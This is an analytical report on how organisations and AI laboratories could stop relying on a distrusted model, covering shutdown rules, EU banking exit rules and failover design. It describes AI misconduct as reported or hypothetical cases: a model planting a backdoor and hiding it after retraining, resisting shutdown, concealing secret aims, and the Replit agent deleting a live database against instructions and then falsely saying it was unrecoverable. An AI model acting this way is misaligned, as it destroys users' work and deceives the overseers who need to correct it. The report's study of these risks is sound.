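Some people expect a laboratory to keep using a valuable model even after finding evidence that the model was working against it. Part of their argument is commercial. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent in staying at the frontier. It has signed cloud computing contracts worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic plans for each Claude to help build the next and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Wang and Soni cite analysts who think no leading laboratory would slow down and hand its competitors an advantage.

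The evidence of bad intent would also probably be ambiguous. Suppose engineers find that a model has inserted a backdoor into the company's training system. The model might intend to use it, but it might also have copied a bad habit from its training data or mistaken the situation for a test. A manager facing a release date could accept an innocent explanation and find engineers who believe it. The company could then retrain the model until the behaviour no longer appears, which might fix the problem or might only teach the model to hide it better.

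OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against this view. It shelved a flagship model a month or less before launch, losing sales and suffering some embarrassment. It also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools. Anthropic published a worse risk rating while it was preparing to sell shares.

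These examples show that laboratories will accept a delay, but the delays were short and OpenAI had a good substitute. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to accept the delay, in addition to the safety reason, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did. A harder case would be a model that served customers very well but seemed to be undermining its developer's safety research. No laboratory is publicly known to have voluntarily withdrawn a widely used model for a reason like that.

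The commercial argument for staying is also weaker if the developer has kept the previous model running, because its managers could then switch to a slightly slower model that they trust more. If the whole model family turned out to have the fault, they would not have this option, and the argument would apply in full.

### Microsoft's shutdown rule

A developer that decides to switch off a model also needs the model not to interfere. Anthropic's prospectus lists attempts to "resist shutdown" among the behaviours its models could exhibit. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal, describes the Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft drafted for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather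 than work around the rules.

The second rule supports the first because a model with an unfinished job has a reason to keep running, even if it has no interest in its own survival. Giving completion a lower priority removes some of that reason. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft will find it harder to check whether its models follow the rule than to write it, partly because a model may recognise a shutdown drill as a test. The rule also does nothing to reduce the company's own dependence on its models. If a model stops as required halfway through rebuilding a payments system, someone is still left with an unfinished system.

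### Making promises to a model

A model with aims of its own has good reason to hide them if it expects its developer to retrain or delete it after discovering them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing that incentive by letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue. They compare the relationship between humans and a misaligned AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking first even though both would prefer peace. With these rights, each side could gain from a long series of trades, and would lose those gains by attacking.

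The developer's promises have to be credible. Suppose a model values its secret aim at 100 and thinks staying quiet gives it a 5% chance of achieving it, so staying quiet is worth 5 on average. The developer offers it something worth 10, such as resources for a project of its choice, if it reveals the aim. If the model thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will keep its promise, the offer is worth only 3 and the model should stay quiet. At 80%, the offer is worth 8 and the model should accept. This is why Salib and Goldstein want courts to enforce the agreements. A developer's promise alone is weak, particularly when the developer regularly tests its models with invented scenarios, because a model that suspects a test may think the offer is part of it.

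The main objection is that a promise does not reveal what a model intends. A harmless model and a harmful one can both accept the same agreement and keep to it while it suits them. A harmful model that rates its chances at 20% would turn down the offer in the example even if it trusted the developer completely, so a model's silence is poor evidence that it has nothing to confess. A harmless model might also invent a secret aim to collect the reward, but the developer could guard against this by rewarding only information it can check, such as the location of a hidden flaw in its code.

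Salib and Goldstein could reply that an agreement is useful even if it reveals nothing, because it gives a model less reason to do harm. In the decision model, this would be a form of trust-building that lowers *p* without helping anyone estimate it. The developer would still need other evidence to decide whether *p* had fallen far enough to keep the model, and asking the model whether the agreement had worked would not provide that evidence.

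## Bank rules that require an exit plan

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks in the European Union to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier, and to test that plan while they are still on good terms with the supplier. An AI laboratory, by contrast, can decide for itself whether to keep an older model ready in case it stops trusting the new one.

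The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, and DORA applies to most kinds of them, including insurers and stock exchanges. DORA was written mainly with cloud computing and cyberattacks in mind, but its definition of a technology service is wide enough to include a language model that a bank uses over the internet. More than 90% of the banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026).

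Without such a law, a bank would probably prepare too little, because its customers and other banks would bear part of the loss if its payments stopped. DORA makes the bank pay some of the cost of leaving up front, whether or not it expects to leave.

### What DORA requires

The strictest duties in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, apply to services that support a "critical or important function". This is roughly a function whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance.

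Under Article 28(3) of DORA, each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark those that support critical functions. It must report on new contracts at least once a year and show its supervisor the full register on request. A similar register could have helped American defence contractors when the Pentagon told them to find out where they relied on Claude. But a register of contracts omits technology that a firm uses without one. DoorDash, for example, had no contract with the Chinese developers whose models it downloaded. A bank in its position would have to find those models through the inventory of technology that DORA also requires.

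Before signing a contract for a critical function, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical work (Article 29). It must also weigh the risks of subcontracting. For example, a bank might buy screening software from a company that runs a second company's model on a third company's servers, and a problem at any of the three could stop the screening. The firm may still sign, because DORA doesn't forbid dependence on a single supplier.

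Article 28(7) requires that the firm be able to end the contract in any of four circumstances:

- The supplier has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- The firm's monitoring has found something that could alter how well the service performs, including a material change at the supplier.
- The supplier has shown weaknesses in managing its technology risks, particularly in protecting data.
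- The arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively.

The contract must also set notice periods and guarantee the return of the firm's data in an accessible format. For critical functions, Article 30 adds performance targets, rights to inspect the supplier, and a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm switches suppliers or takes the work in-house. The NHS has a similar right in its contract with Palantir, but the rules require a bank's supplier to offer one.

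Article 28(8) requires an exit plan for each critical service. The firm has to identify alternatives, write down how it would move to them, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving clients a worse service. The ECB's draft guide on cloud suppliers was more detailed, recommending that plans list the main milestones, the tasks and skills involved, and the likely time and cost (DLA Piper's *New ECB Guidelines on Outsourcing Cloud Services*).

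### Planned and stressed exits

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, distinguishes two kinds of exit in its 2021 guidance. A firm makes a planned exit for commercial, performance or strategic reasons, and can usually choose the date. It makes a stressed exit when an event such as the supplier's insolvency forces it to leave. The PRA expects firms to plan for both but is most concerned with stressed exits. It lets firms decide how to keep the service going, for example by bringing the work in-house or using a back-up supplier.

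In its draft guide, the ECB also asked banks to prepare for stressed situations, including the cloud company suspending or ending the service.

Distrust of a working model fits neither kind of exit very well. The supplier is still in business and willing to help, as in a planned exit, but the bank may want to stop relying on the model the same day. A bank that classifies this as a performance problem could follow a 12-month plan when it needs the plan it wrote for a supplier's insolvency.

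### What the Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act lets customers in every industry leave a cloud provider without proving that anything is wrong. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice. It must then complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend this period once, and gets at least another 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching, but they may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

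The Act covers services based on how they deliver computing power, whether or not they involve AI. It should normally cover a model that a bank rents as a standard, scalable online service, as well as a cloud platform for building AI tools. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines isn't a service, so the Act gives the bank no rights against the model's developer, but the bank doesn't need any to stop using the model. If the bank rents servers to run that model, the Act covers the rental. Products built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the Act's duties.

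A bank that leaves a supplier can take its own data, such as the alerts it sent and the answers it received, but not the supplier's trade secrets, which would normally include the model. Software providers have to offer open interfaces and export the data in a usable format. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as computing and storage, have to help the customer get comparable results after the move. The supplier of a language model therefore has no duty to make the bank's instructions work on a competitor's model, although this may be most of the work of switching.

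### A bank that stops trusting its screening model

Suppose a bank's payment software produces 600 alerts a day about possible money laundering. A rented language model closes 420 of them as harmless and sends the other 180 to nine investigators. In March one investigator reopens some closed alerts and finds that the model has been clearing payments to a group of shell companies, giving a different plausible explanation each time. The supplier blames the bank's instructions. The service has never gone down, and it meets every target in the contract.

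| Step | Rule | Who acts | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every use of the model | DORA, Article 28(3) | The team that manages supplier risk | An up-to-date register that identifies the model |
| Keep screening payments | DORA, Article 28(8) | Compliance staff | A tested fallback and people trained to use it |
| Give notice | DORA, Articles 28(7) and 30(2); Data Act, Article 25 | Senior managers and lawyers | A right to terminate that fits the problem |
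| Recover the records | DORA, Article 30(2); Data Act, Article 25 | The supplier and the bank's engineers | An agreed format and somewhere to store them |
| Move to a substitute | DORA, Articles 28(8) and 30(3) | The bank and both suppliers | A long enough transition period and a substitute tested on past alerts |

The second step is the most urgent, because the law doesn't allow the bank to stop looking for money laundering while it changes supplier. If an investigator needs 20 minutes for each alert, the 420 alerts a day that the model used to close will take 140 hours. The bank would need 20 investigators working seven hours a day, in addition to the existing nine. A plan for staff to review alerts manually is useless unless it also states where those 20 people will come from.

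Containment would need fewer additional staff. The bank could let the model keep sorting alerts and have five extra investigators check the riskiest quarter of those it closes. This might be tolerable for a few months while the bank tests another model.

The bank's best legal ground for leaving is that its monitoring found a problem affecting the service's performance. It has a record of the bad decisions to show the supplier. Its case would be weaker if it only suspected that the model behaved better during tests than in ordinary use, or if it had stopped trusting the company behind the model. The supplier could then dispute that any of DORA's four grounds applied. The bank can avoid that dispute by giving two months' notice under the Data Act.

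DORA's transition period helps a bank less when it distrusts an AI system than when the supplier becomes insolvent. It guarantees that the supplier will keep providing the service, but the bank also keeps relying on doubtful decisions until the transition ends. The Pentagon accepted the same kind of risk when it gave itself six months to remove Claude.

The bank also has to decide how many of the model's past decisions to review. Over 250 working days the model has closed about 105,000 alerts, and some may need to be reopened. An exit plan written for an outage is unlikely to cover this, since an outage doesn't usually cast doubt on a service's earlier work.

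DORA mostly anticipates emergencies, but its wording covers more. Article 28(8) requires firms to plan for a supplier's failure, but also for a decline in quality and for "any material risk" to the appropriate and continuous use of the service. A distrusted model can easily be such a risk. An outage is obvious within minutes, whereas somebody has to decide that a working model is no longer good enough, and DORA doesn't specify how much doubt should trigger the plan. The bank could set a threshold in advance, for example by rechecking 200 closed alerts every month and switching to the fallback if more than four turned out to be wrong.

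Supervisors have mostly focused on the use of advanced AI in cyberattacks. The ECB asked all the banks it supervises for action plans on frontier models by the end of October 2026 because those models make it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' systems.

### Suppliers that regulators oversee directly

A bank can't do much by itself about a fault at a cloud company that hundreds of other banks also use, so both the EU and Britain now oversee the most important suppliers directly. Regulators do the trust-building once on behalf of many customers. This could make a bank less likely to need to leave a supplier, but it doesn't make leaving easier.

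The EU's financial supervisors published their first list of critical technology providers in November 2025. They used firms' registers to work out who depended on whom, then judged how important each provider was and how easily firms could replace it (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

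Britain designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. Regulators can demand information from them, assess their resilience and enforce special rules (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

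Neither the EU's first list nor the British one includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop models too, but British oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so designating a company doesn't automatically cover every model it sells. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate particular AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

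Designating an AI developer would give regulators a better view of the developer's security and its ability to recover from a breakdown. It wouldn't necessarily show them whether the developer's model was good at spotting money laundering, which each bank would still have to find out for itself.

The EU may also have limited power over American companies (Clancy and Pielichata, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, 2026). DORA addresses part of the problem by barring financial firms from using a designated non-EU provider unless the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. British and EU regulators have also agreed to coordinate their oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026).

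### Do exit plans work?

Supervisors have published more about how hard it is to replace suppliers than about what happened when firms tried. According to 2023 ECB data cited in Allen & Overy's *Outsourcing on the rise*, large banks could not bring the work back in-house for 20% of their outsourcing contracts and could not find another supplier for 5%. Half of the contracts covered time-critical work.

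Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing* gives much gloomier figures. In the registers it discusses, about 82% of critical or important arrangements were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, and 95% of those were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because "difficult" covers many contracts that a bank could leave with enough time and money, and those are the contracts for which an exit plan is most useful.

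DORA requires banks to be able to leave even the few services that have no substitute, which banks report they can't do. German banks said so fairly openly. The ECB's draft guide told banks to consider the challenges of finding another provider "if an exit is required", and the German Banking Industry Committee proposed adding "and possible" (GBIC, 2024). The ECB (2025) later described its guide as a set of good practices that banks can use. DORA, however, is binding and makes no exception for cases where leaving is impossible.

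The British bank TSB had years to prepare for its exit from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, but the move still went badly. In April 2018 it transferred customers' accounts to a new platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform immediately failed, disrupting every branch and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million. Replacing a whole banking platform is a much larger task than replacing one model, and TSB moved before the current rules existed. Still, a right to retrieve data would not have helped TSB, because the failure was in the new platform.

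Leaving a supplier doesn't remove technology risk either. Suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The rest had other causes, so a bank that takes work in-house may be replacing one source of failure with another.

### Paper plans, small firms and shared substitutes

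Critics say many exit plans would fail if a bank actually left its supplier. Copla, which sells compliance software, argues that a service can be "perfectly legal to terminate and still be operationally immovable" (FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*). Copla benefits if banks worry about this, but the screening example supports its argument, since a bank could have a flawless termination clause and still be 20 investigators short.

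Regulators are responding by checking what banks can do as well as their written plans. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published on 19 November, include a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud companies. Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the review will examine whether banks can maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier can no longer provide them. That is a sensible test for an outage. To cover distrust as well, supervisors could ask a bank to run its fallback for a day while the normal service is still working, and compare the two sets of decisions.

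Testing is expensive for small firms. If a lender pays €20,000 a year for a model and a realistic exit test costs €50,000, it may reasonably decide not to use the model for anything critical. It might also choose the largest supplier because that company already has a contract that meets DORA's requirements, which would increase the concentration that regulators worry about. To limit the burden, DORA scales the duties to a firm's size and risk. The smallest firms, with fewer than ten staff, don't need a formal strategy on supplier risk and can let an independent auditor appointed by the supplier carry out inspections for them.

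Using people as the fallback won't remove the need for an exit plan either. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority finalised guidelines that require exit strategies for critical services outside technology too (Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026)). If the bank in the example hired an outside firm of investigators, it would eventually need a plan for ending that arrangement as well. Firms will have two years to make existing critical contracts comply, according to Mondaq's *Third-party Risk Management*.

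The hardest objection to answer is that substitutes may depend on the same few companies. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers. A bank that switches models but stays on the same cloud is protected against a bad model but not against a cloud failure. The payments processor Form3 runs its services on several clouds at once to avoid this, but smaller companies may not be able to afford it.

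Exit plans can also fail together. Suppose ten banks use the same screening model and the same fallback model. Each bank tests its plan on a different day, and each test succeeds. If a serious fault in the first model then becomes public, all ten will switch in the same week, and the fallback supplier will face ten times the load measured in any test. No bank can foresee this alone, because it doesn't know the others' plans. Supervisors could identify shared fallbacks by asking banks to name their fallback suppliers and comparing the answers, much as they used the registers to choose the critical providers.

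## Building AI systems that can be cut off without stopping the work

European banks must have a plan for leaving an important supplier, but how quickly an organisation can cut off an AI system depends largely on how its engineers connected the system. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software, had no fallback plan when an AI agent deleted his live database in July 2025.

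### The deleted database at SaaStr

Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. On the ninth day, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's account, it could do this because Replit used one database for both testing and live work. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything, but these warnings were only text for the model to follow, and nothing in the software stopped it from deleting the records.

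The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state. Lemkin had relied on the system that caused the damage for advice on repairing it. An organisation can avoid that mistake by keeping its own recovery instructions and testing them.

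Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and announced several changes within days. The main change gave each app separate development and live databases and restricted the agent to the development database by default. This was still being tested when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it, but Replit now documents it as standard. The separation is a much better safeguard than another warning to the agent, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. But it doesn't protect a user who publishes faulty code that the agent wrote.

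Lemkin vowed never to trust Replit again, but he was back to using it by 22 July. He said that other platforms wouldn't be much better and that he knew Replit best (Athrappully, 2025, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*). In the decision model's terms, leaving would have had an exit cost without reducing the risk much, so staying was reasonable.

He did limit what AI-built software could damage. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* describes how he built a new homepage with these tools but left more than ten years of articles on the company's old website. If the new page failed, SaaStr would keep its content and search rankings.

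By 2026, though, SaaStr had three people and more than 20 agents, and its main marketing agent ran on Replit. In an account published by SaaStr, Lemkin credits that agent's best work to months of feedback, stored history and connections to other systems. He calls these a "moat", meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. SaaStr might find them just as hard to move to another platform. Replit's repairs gave Lemkin a reason to stay, and he had more to lose by leaving as the agent built up feedback, history and connections.

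### Finding every use of the model

An organisation that wants to switch off a model first needs an inventory of the programs that send requests to the model. The inventory should also record what each program does with the answers and who maintains it. Otherwise, switching off the model may break something that nobody remembered depended on it.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines what happened to open-source applications when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model they used. An estimated 82% of the switches to another model came after the shutdown date. Some of these applications may have been idle, since only 40% of the late switches clearly repaired something in use. In 94% of cases programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code, and in 26% they had to change three or more files. Some failures were hard to notice. One app for identifying dog breeds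 returned "Golden Retriever" for every dog, because its code hid the error instead of reporting it.

A gateway is a program inside the organisation that passes every AI request to the model the organisation has chosen. Engineers can then redirect all the requests from one place, which reduces dependence on any one supplier's connection. Without a gateway, a company with 50 programs calling the same model would have to change each of them. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an essay by an independent researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the gateway the only non-negotiable part of moving away from a supplier, though that is too strong for an office with one chatbot.

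There is little evidence that gateways help. Only 3% of the changes in Kim's study were in code that already had a gateway or something like it, and 70% of these still came late, about the same share as the rest. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the repair smaller, but programmers added a median of 20 lines where there was a layer and 8 where there wasn't, perhaps because the projects with a layer were more complicated. The length of notice seems to matter more. About 89% of changes came late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. A gateway makes switching easier, but someone still has to choose a substitute and test it in time.

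The organisation also needs its own copies of its prompts, data and logs, in formats that other software can read. Without them, the substitute starts with no instructions or history. The logs also let staff find the decisions a distrusted model has already made.

The format of these records can matter a great deal. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave each of two models, Llama and Qwen, memories written by the other. When the memories followed a fixed form, accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points. With free-form notes, Qwen scored 13.3 points lower using Llama's notes than its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher using Qwen's. The form was designed for this artificial task, so a real office would probably see a smaller benefit. Still, a claim record with separate boxes for the date, amount and reason is safer to hand over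 than a page of the old model's notes.

### Limiting what the model can change

Narrow permissions make an organisation less dependent on the model's good behaviour. A model that drafts letters doesn't need a password to the payments system. If each agent has its own account, an administrator can also withdraw one permission, such as the ability to change records, without stopping the rest of the work. DoorDash goes further by treating everything its models produce as untrusted.

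Mistakes are easier to fix when actions can be reversed. A database can keep the old version of each record whenever a program changes it, and the organisation can hold a payment for an hour before it leaves the bank. The organisation then has less need to catch errors immediately. A person should approve actions that can't be undone, such as telling a customer that their insurance won't pay for a flooded kitchen.

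### Testing a substitute before it is needed

An organisation can compare possible replacements by testing them on past cases with known good answers, instead of relying on the supplier's claims or on public test scores, which can hide worse performance on some tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. A company whose work resembled those prompts would have got worse results after upgrading.

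Repeating the questions mattered because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu cite earlier research on small open-weight models in which asking once missed 42% of the questions where performance had really changed. Organisations can't easily avoid repeated testing by predicting which answers will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined several possible warning signs and found none that worked everywhere.

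Test cases soon go out of date, so it also helps to run a second model alongside the first. The second model receives a share of the real work and staff compare its answers with the first model's, but only the first model's answers take effect. This reveals problems that the test cases miss. It also keeps the second model connected and staff familiar with it, so the organisation depends less on the first.

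A second model doesn't help if both models fail or if the organisation loses confidence in AI altogether. In those cases, the organisation needs a manual fallback and people who have practised it recently. The colonoscopy studies and the effects of staff turnover suggest that it can't assume staff who only check a model's work will remain able to do the work themselves.

### An insurer switches off its claims model

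Suppose an insurer receives 840 home insurance claims every working day. A model reads each claim, drafts a decision and updates the record, and a handler takes 10 minutes to check the result. The checks take 140 hours a day, which is all the time the insurer's 20 handlers have if they work seven hours each. Without the model, each claim would take a handler 40 minutes.

The insurer discovers that the model has been rejecting valid claims for water damage, and switches it off. New claims stay in the inbox as emails and photographs, because only the model turned them into entries in the claims system. Some approved claims go unpaid because the payments program is waiting for a code that the model used to write. Other customers have been asked for more documents, but the list of what they were asked for is in the supplier's account. The model also overwrote old records, so staff can't see the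 earlier versions.

Even if the handlers solve all these problems on the first day, they can complete only 210 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 630. If engineers need 30 working days to connect a substitute, 18,900 claims will be waiting by then. Handlers who take claims in order will have finished only those from the first seven and a half days. A customer whose ceiling collapsed on day 8 could wait more than four weeks for a decision. Clearing the backlog will then take 3,150 hours, even with the substitute's help.

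Now suppose the insurer had redesigned the work a year earlier, in these steps:

1. Engineers list every use of the model and find one that managers had forgotten, a nightly program that looks for duplicate claims.
2. They send all the requests through a gateway.
3. The model fills in a fixed form giving the relevant policy clause, the amount, the reason and any missing documents. The insurer stores the forms in its own database.
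4. The model loses its access to the claim records. An ordinary program updates them after a handler approves the form, writes the payment code and keeps the old version.
5. Staff collect 300 past claims with agreed outcomes, including some awkward ones, and use them to choose a substitute.
6. The substitute drafts decisions on 42 claims a day, or 5%, and handlers compare them with the first model's.
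7. The 20 handlers, and 12 former handlers who now work in other departments, each spend half a day a month doing claims without AI.

The insurer switches off the same model for the same reason. It already knows that the substitute processes 90% of claims well but does badly on the rest, such as subsidence claims with long surveyors' reports. Handlers do those 84 claims a day themselves, which takes 56 hours. They spend 12 minutes instead of 10 on each of the substitute's 756 drafts, which takes another 151 hours. The total of 207 hours is more than the 20 handlers can work, so the 12 former handlers join them.

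The changeover takes up the first morning and leaves about 400 claims waiting. The enlarged team has 17 spare hours a day and clears them in about six working days. Payments continue throughout. A supervisor searches the logs for rejected water damage claims and reopens them.

| | Original workflow | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a substitute is working | 30 working days | One morning |
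| Staff hours needed each day | 560 | 207 |
| Staff hours available each day | 140 | 224 |
| Claims waiting after 10 working days | 6,300 | None |

Adding the same 12 people to the original workflow would not have stopped the backlog from growing. Even if they had still remembered how to do the job, the backlog would have grown by 504 claims a day instead of 630.

### How interchangeable are models?

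The insurer's second switch-off went well because the substitute could do most of the work with the same instructions. Two companies' experience suggests that this kind of substitution is realistic for well-defined tasks.

Verint, which sells software to call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested 11 models. It rejected two because they couldn't reliably produce the format the software needed, and others for accuracy or speed. The main replacement, an open-weight Qwen model, was more accurate than the original and cheaper. Attempts to improve the old prompt for another of the chosen models produced nothing clearly better. This is weak evidence that prompts are portable, because Verint had already used the old prompt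 to eliminate models, so the finalists were those it happened to suit.

Tursio sells a search tool for business data. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Even a 2% failure rate was enough to break the automatic checks that Tursio's software had to pass before release. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less, so Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (*Prompt Migration*, 2025) spelled out what the old prompts had left implicit, which brought the pass rate back to 100%.

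Prompts that people or programs have tuned to one model work less predictably on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that when models used prompts tuned for other models, accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average in a test of whether one statement follows from another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, although one failed on every other model tested. An organisation can therefore expect most prompts to work reasonably well after a switch, but it can't tell which will fail without trying them.

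Software can fail on small differences that people would overlook. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on following instructions, but almost all of the gap disappeared when they ignored minor differences in formatting. A handler reading a letter might not notice such a difference, but a payments program that requires dates in a certain format could reject the whole answer.

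Agents become harder to replace as they build up context and habits. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but not as well as with their own. In *MemCollab* (2026), memories from a larger model lowered a smaller one's score on a programming test from 42.7% to 34.1%. Organisations may reduce the problem by drawing on several models from the start. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), agents given reusable written instructions based on past work scored 73.1% when the instructions drew on several models' work, and between 36.0% and 59.4% when they drew on a single model's.

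A new model may also follow the same rules less strictly. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role, memories and rules, then pressed them to break the rules, for instance by having a manager ask for a shortcut. The models followed the rules in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. Two of the three possible switches between models changed the rate by more than chance would readily explain, one of them only barely. The shared role and memories improved one model's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and made no clear difference to the others, so instructions that improve one agent's compliance may not improve its replacement's.

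On this evidence, models are fairly interchangeable for reading documents and filling in forms, once the organisation has tested the substitute and fixed a few prompts. They are much less interchangeable for an agent like SaaStr's, whose value comes from months of accumulated context. However, Kang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and they acknowledge that closed-weight models may respond differently to inherited instructions.

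### What it costs to keep the option of leaving

The insurer's preparations take about 1,900 hours of staff time a year. Comparing 42 pairs of drafts a day, at five minutes each, takes 875 hours, and the monthly practice adds about 1,000, after subtracting the time those claims would have taken anyway. If the switch-off lasts 30 working days, the redesigned workflow needs about 1,100 fewer extra hours than the original. The preparations would therefore save more staff time than they take only if the insurer had to switch off its model more than once a year.

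The better reason to prepare is to keep thousands of customers from waiting weeks for a decision. The insurer could cut the cost by running the two models side by side for only one month in every three. AI can also help with some of the engineering. In Kim's study, an AI assistant was credited in 43% of the code changes.

Keeping a substitute ready may also mean giving up some of what the best model can do. If only the first model can interpret a 300-page survey, the insurer must either do without that ability or have people read the surveys after a switch-off. Verint replaced one model with two because its main replacement could not process files. The more an organisation has customised a model, the more work it must redo when it switches. In Kim's study, programmers typically added 6 lines of code to replace a model they had only prompted, but 693 lines to replace one they had trained further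 on their own data, because that training could not be used on the new model.

The insurer would usually do better to keep using the stronger model and have a model it controls ready to take over. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience* argues instead that organisations should move their most important decisions to models they control, even if those models are somewhat worse. But a worse model's extra mistakes would affect customers every day. If it wrongly decided an extra 1% of the insurer's claims, and handlers missed the mistakes, there would be 2,100 more wrong decisions a year.

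A substitute can also have the same fault as the model it replaces. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, all three models answered that they would follow the rules every time, then broke them in 3% to 6% of runs. An insurer could not have told which model was safer by asking each one whether it would resist pressure.

Running models side by side has a similar weakness, because it flags only the cases where they disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of the insurer's claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about two of the 840 claims a day, but if they share a flaw, that could rise to 42, and comparing their answers may show nothing unusual. Handlers therefore need to check some claims on which the models agree, preferably reading the claim before they see either draft.

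## Whether organisations should depend on systems they distrust

The insurer that prepared to switch off its claims model spent more staff time preparing than it could expect to save. Whether it should have prepared anyway is partly a moral question, because its policyholders bear much of the risk. Some philosophers object to any dependence that leaves one party at another's mercy, however well the stronger party behaves. Defenders of dependence reply that nobody can get much done without it. Several AI researchers worry more broadly that organisations with good individual reasons to keep their AI systems could together leave society unable to give them up.

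### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* defends an idea of freedom from ancient Rome. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it. Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. He calls this power domination and accepts that a company can have it, for example over staff it can fire at will.

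Applied to an AI supplier, the argument runs as follows:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity.
2. Domination is wrong even if the stronger party never interferes.
3. A supplier can withdraw, alter or reprice a system that its customer can't work without.
4. An organisation should therefore not depend on such a supplier.

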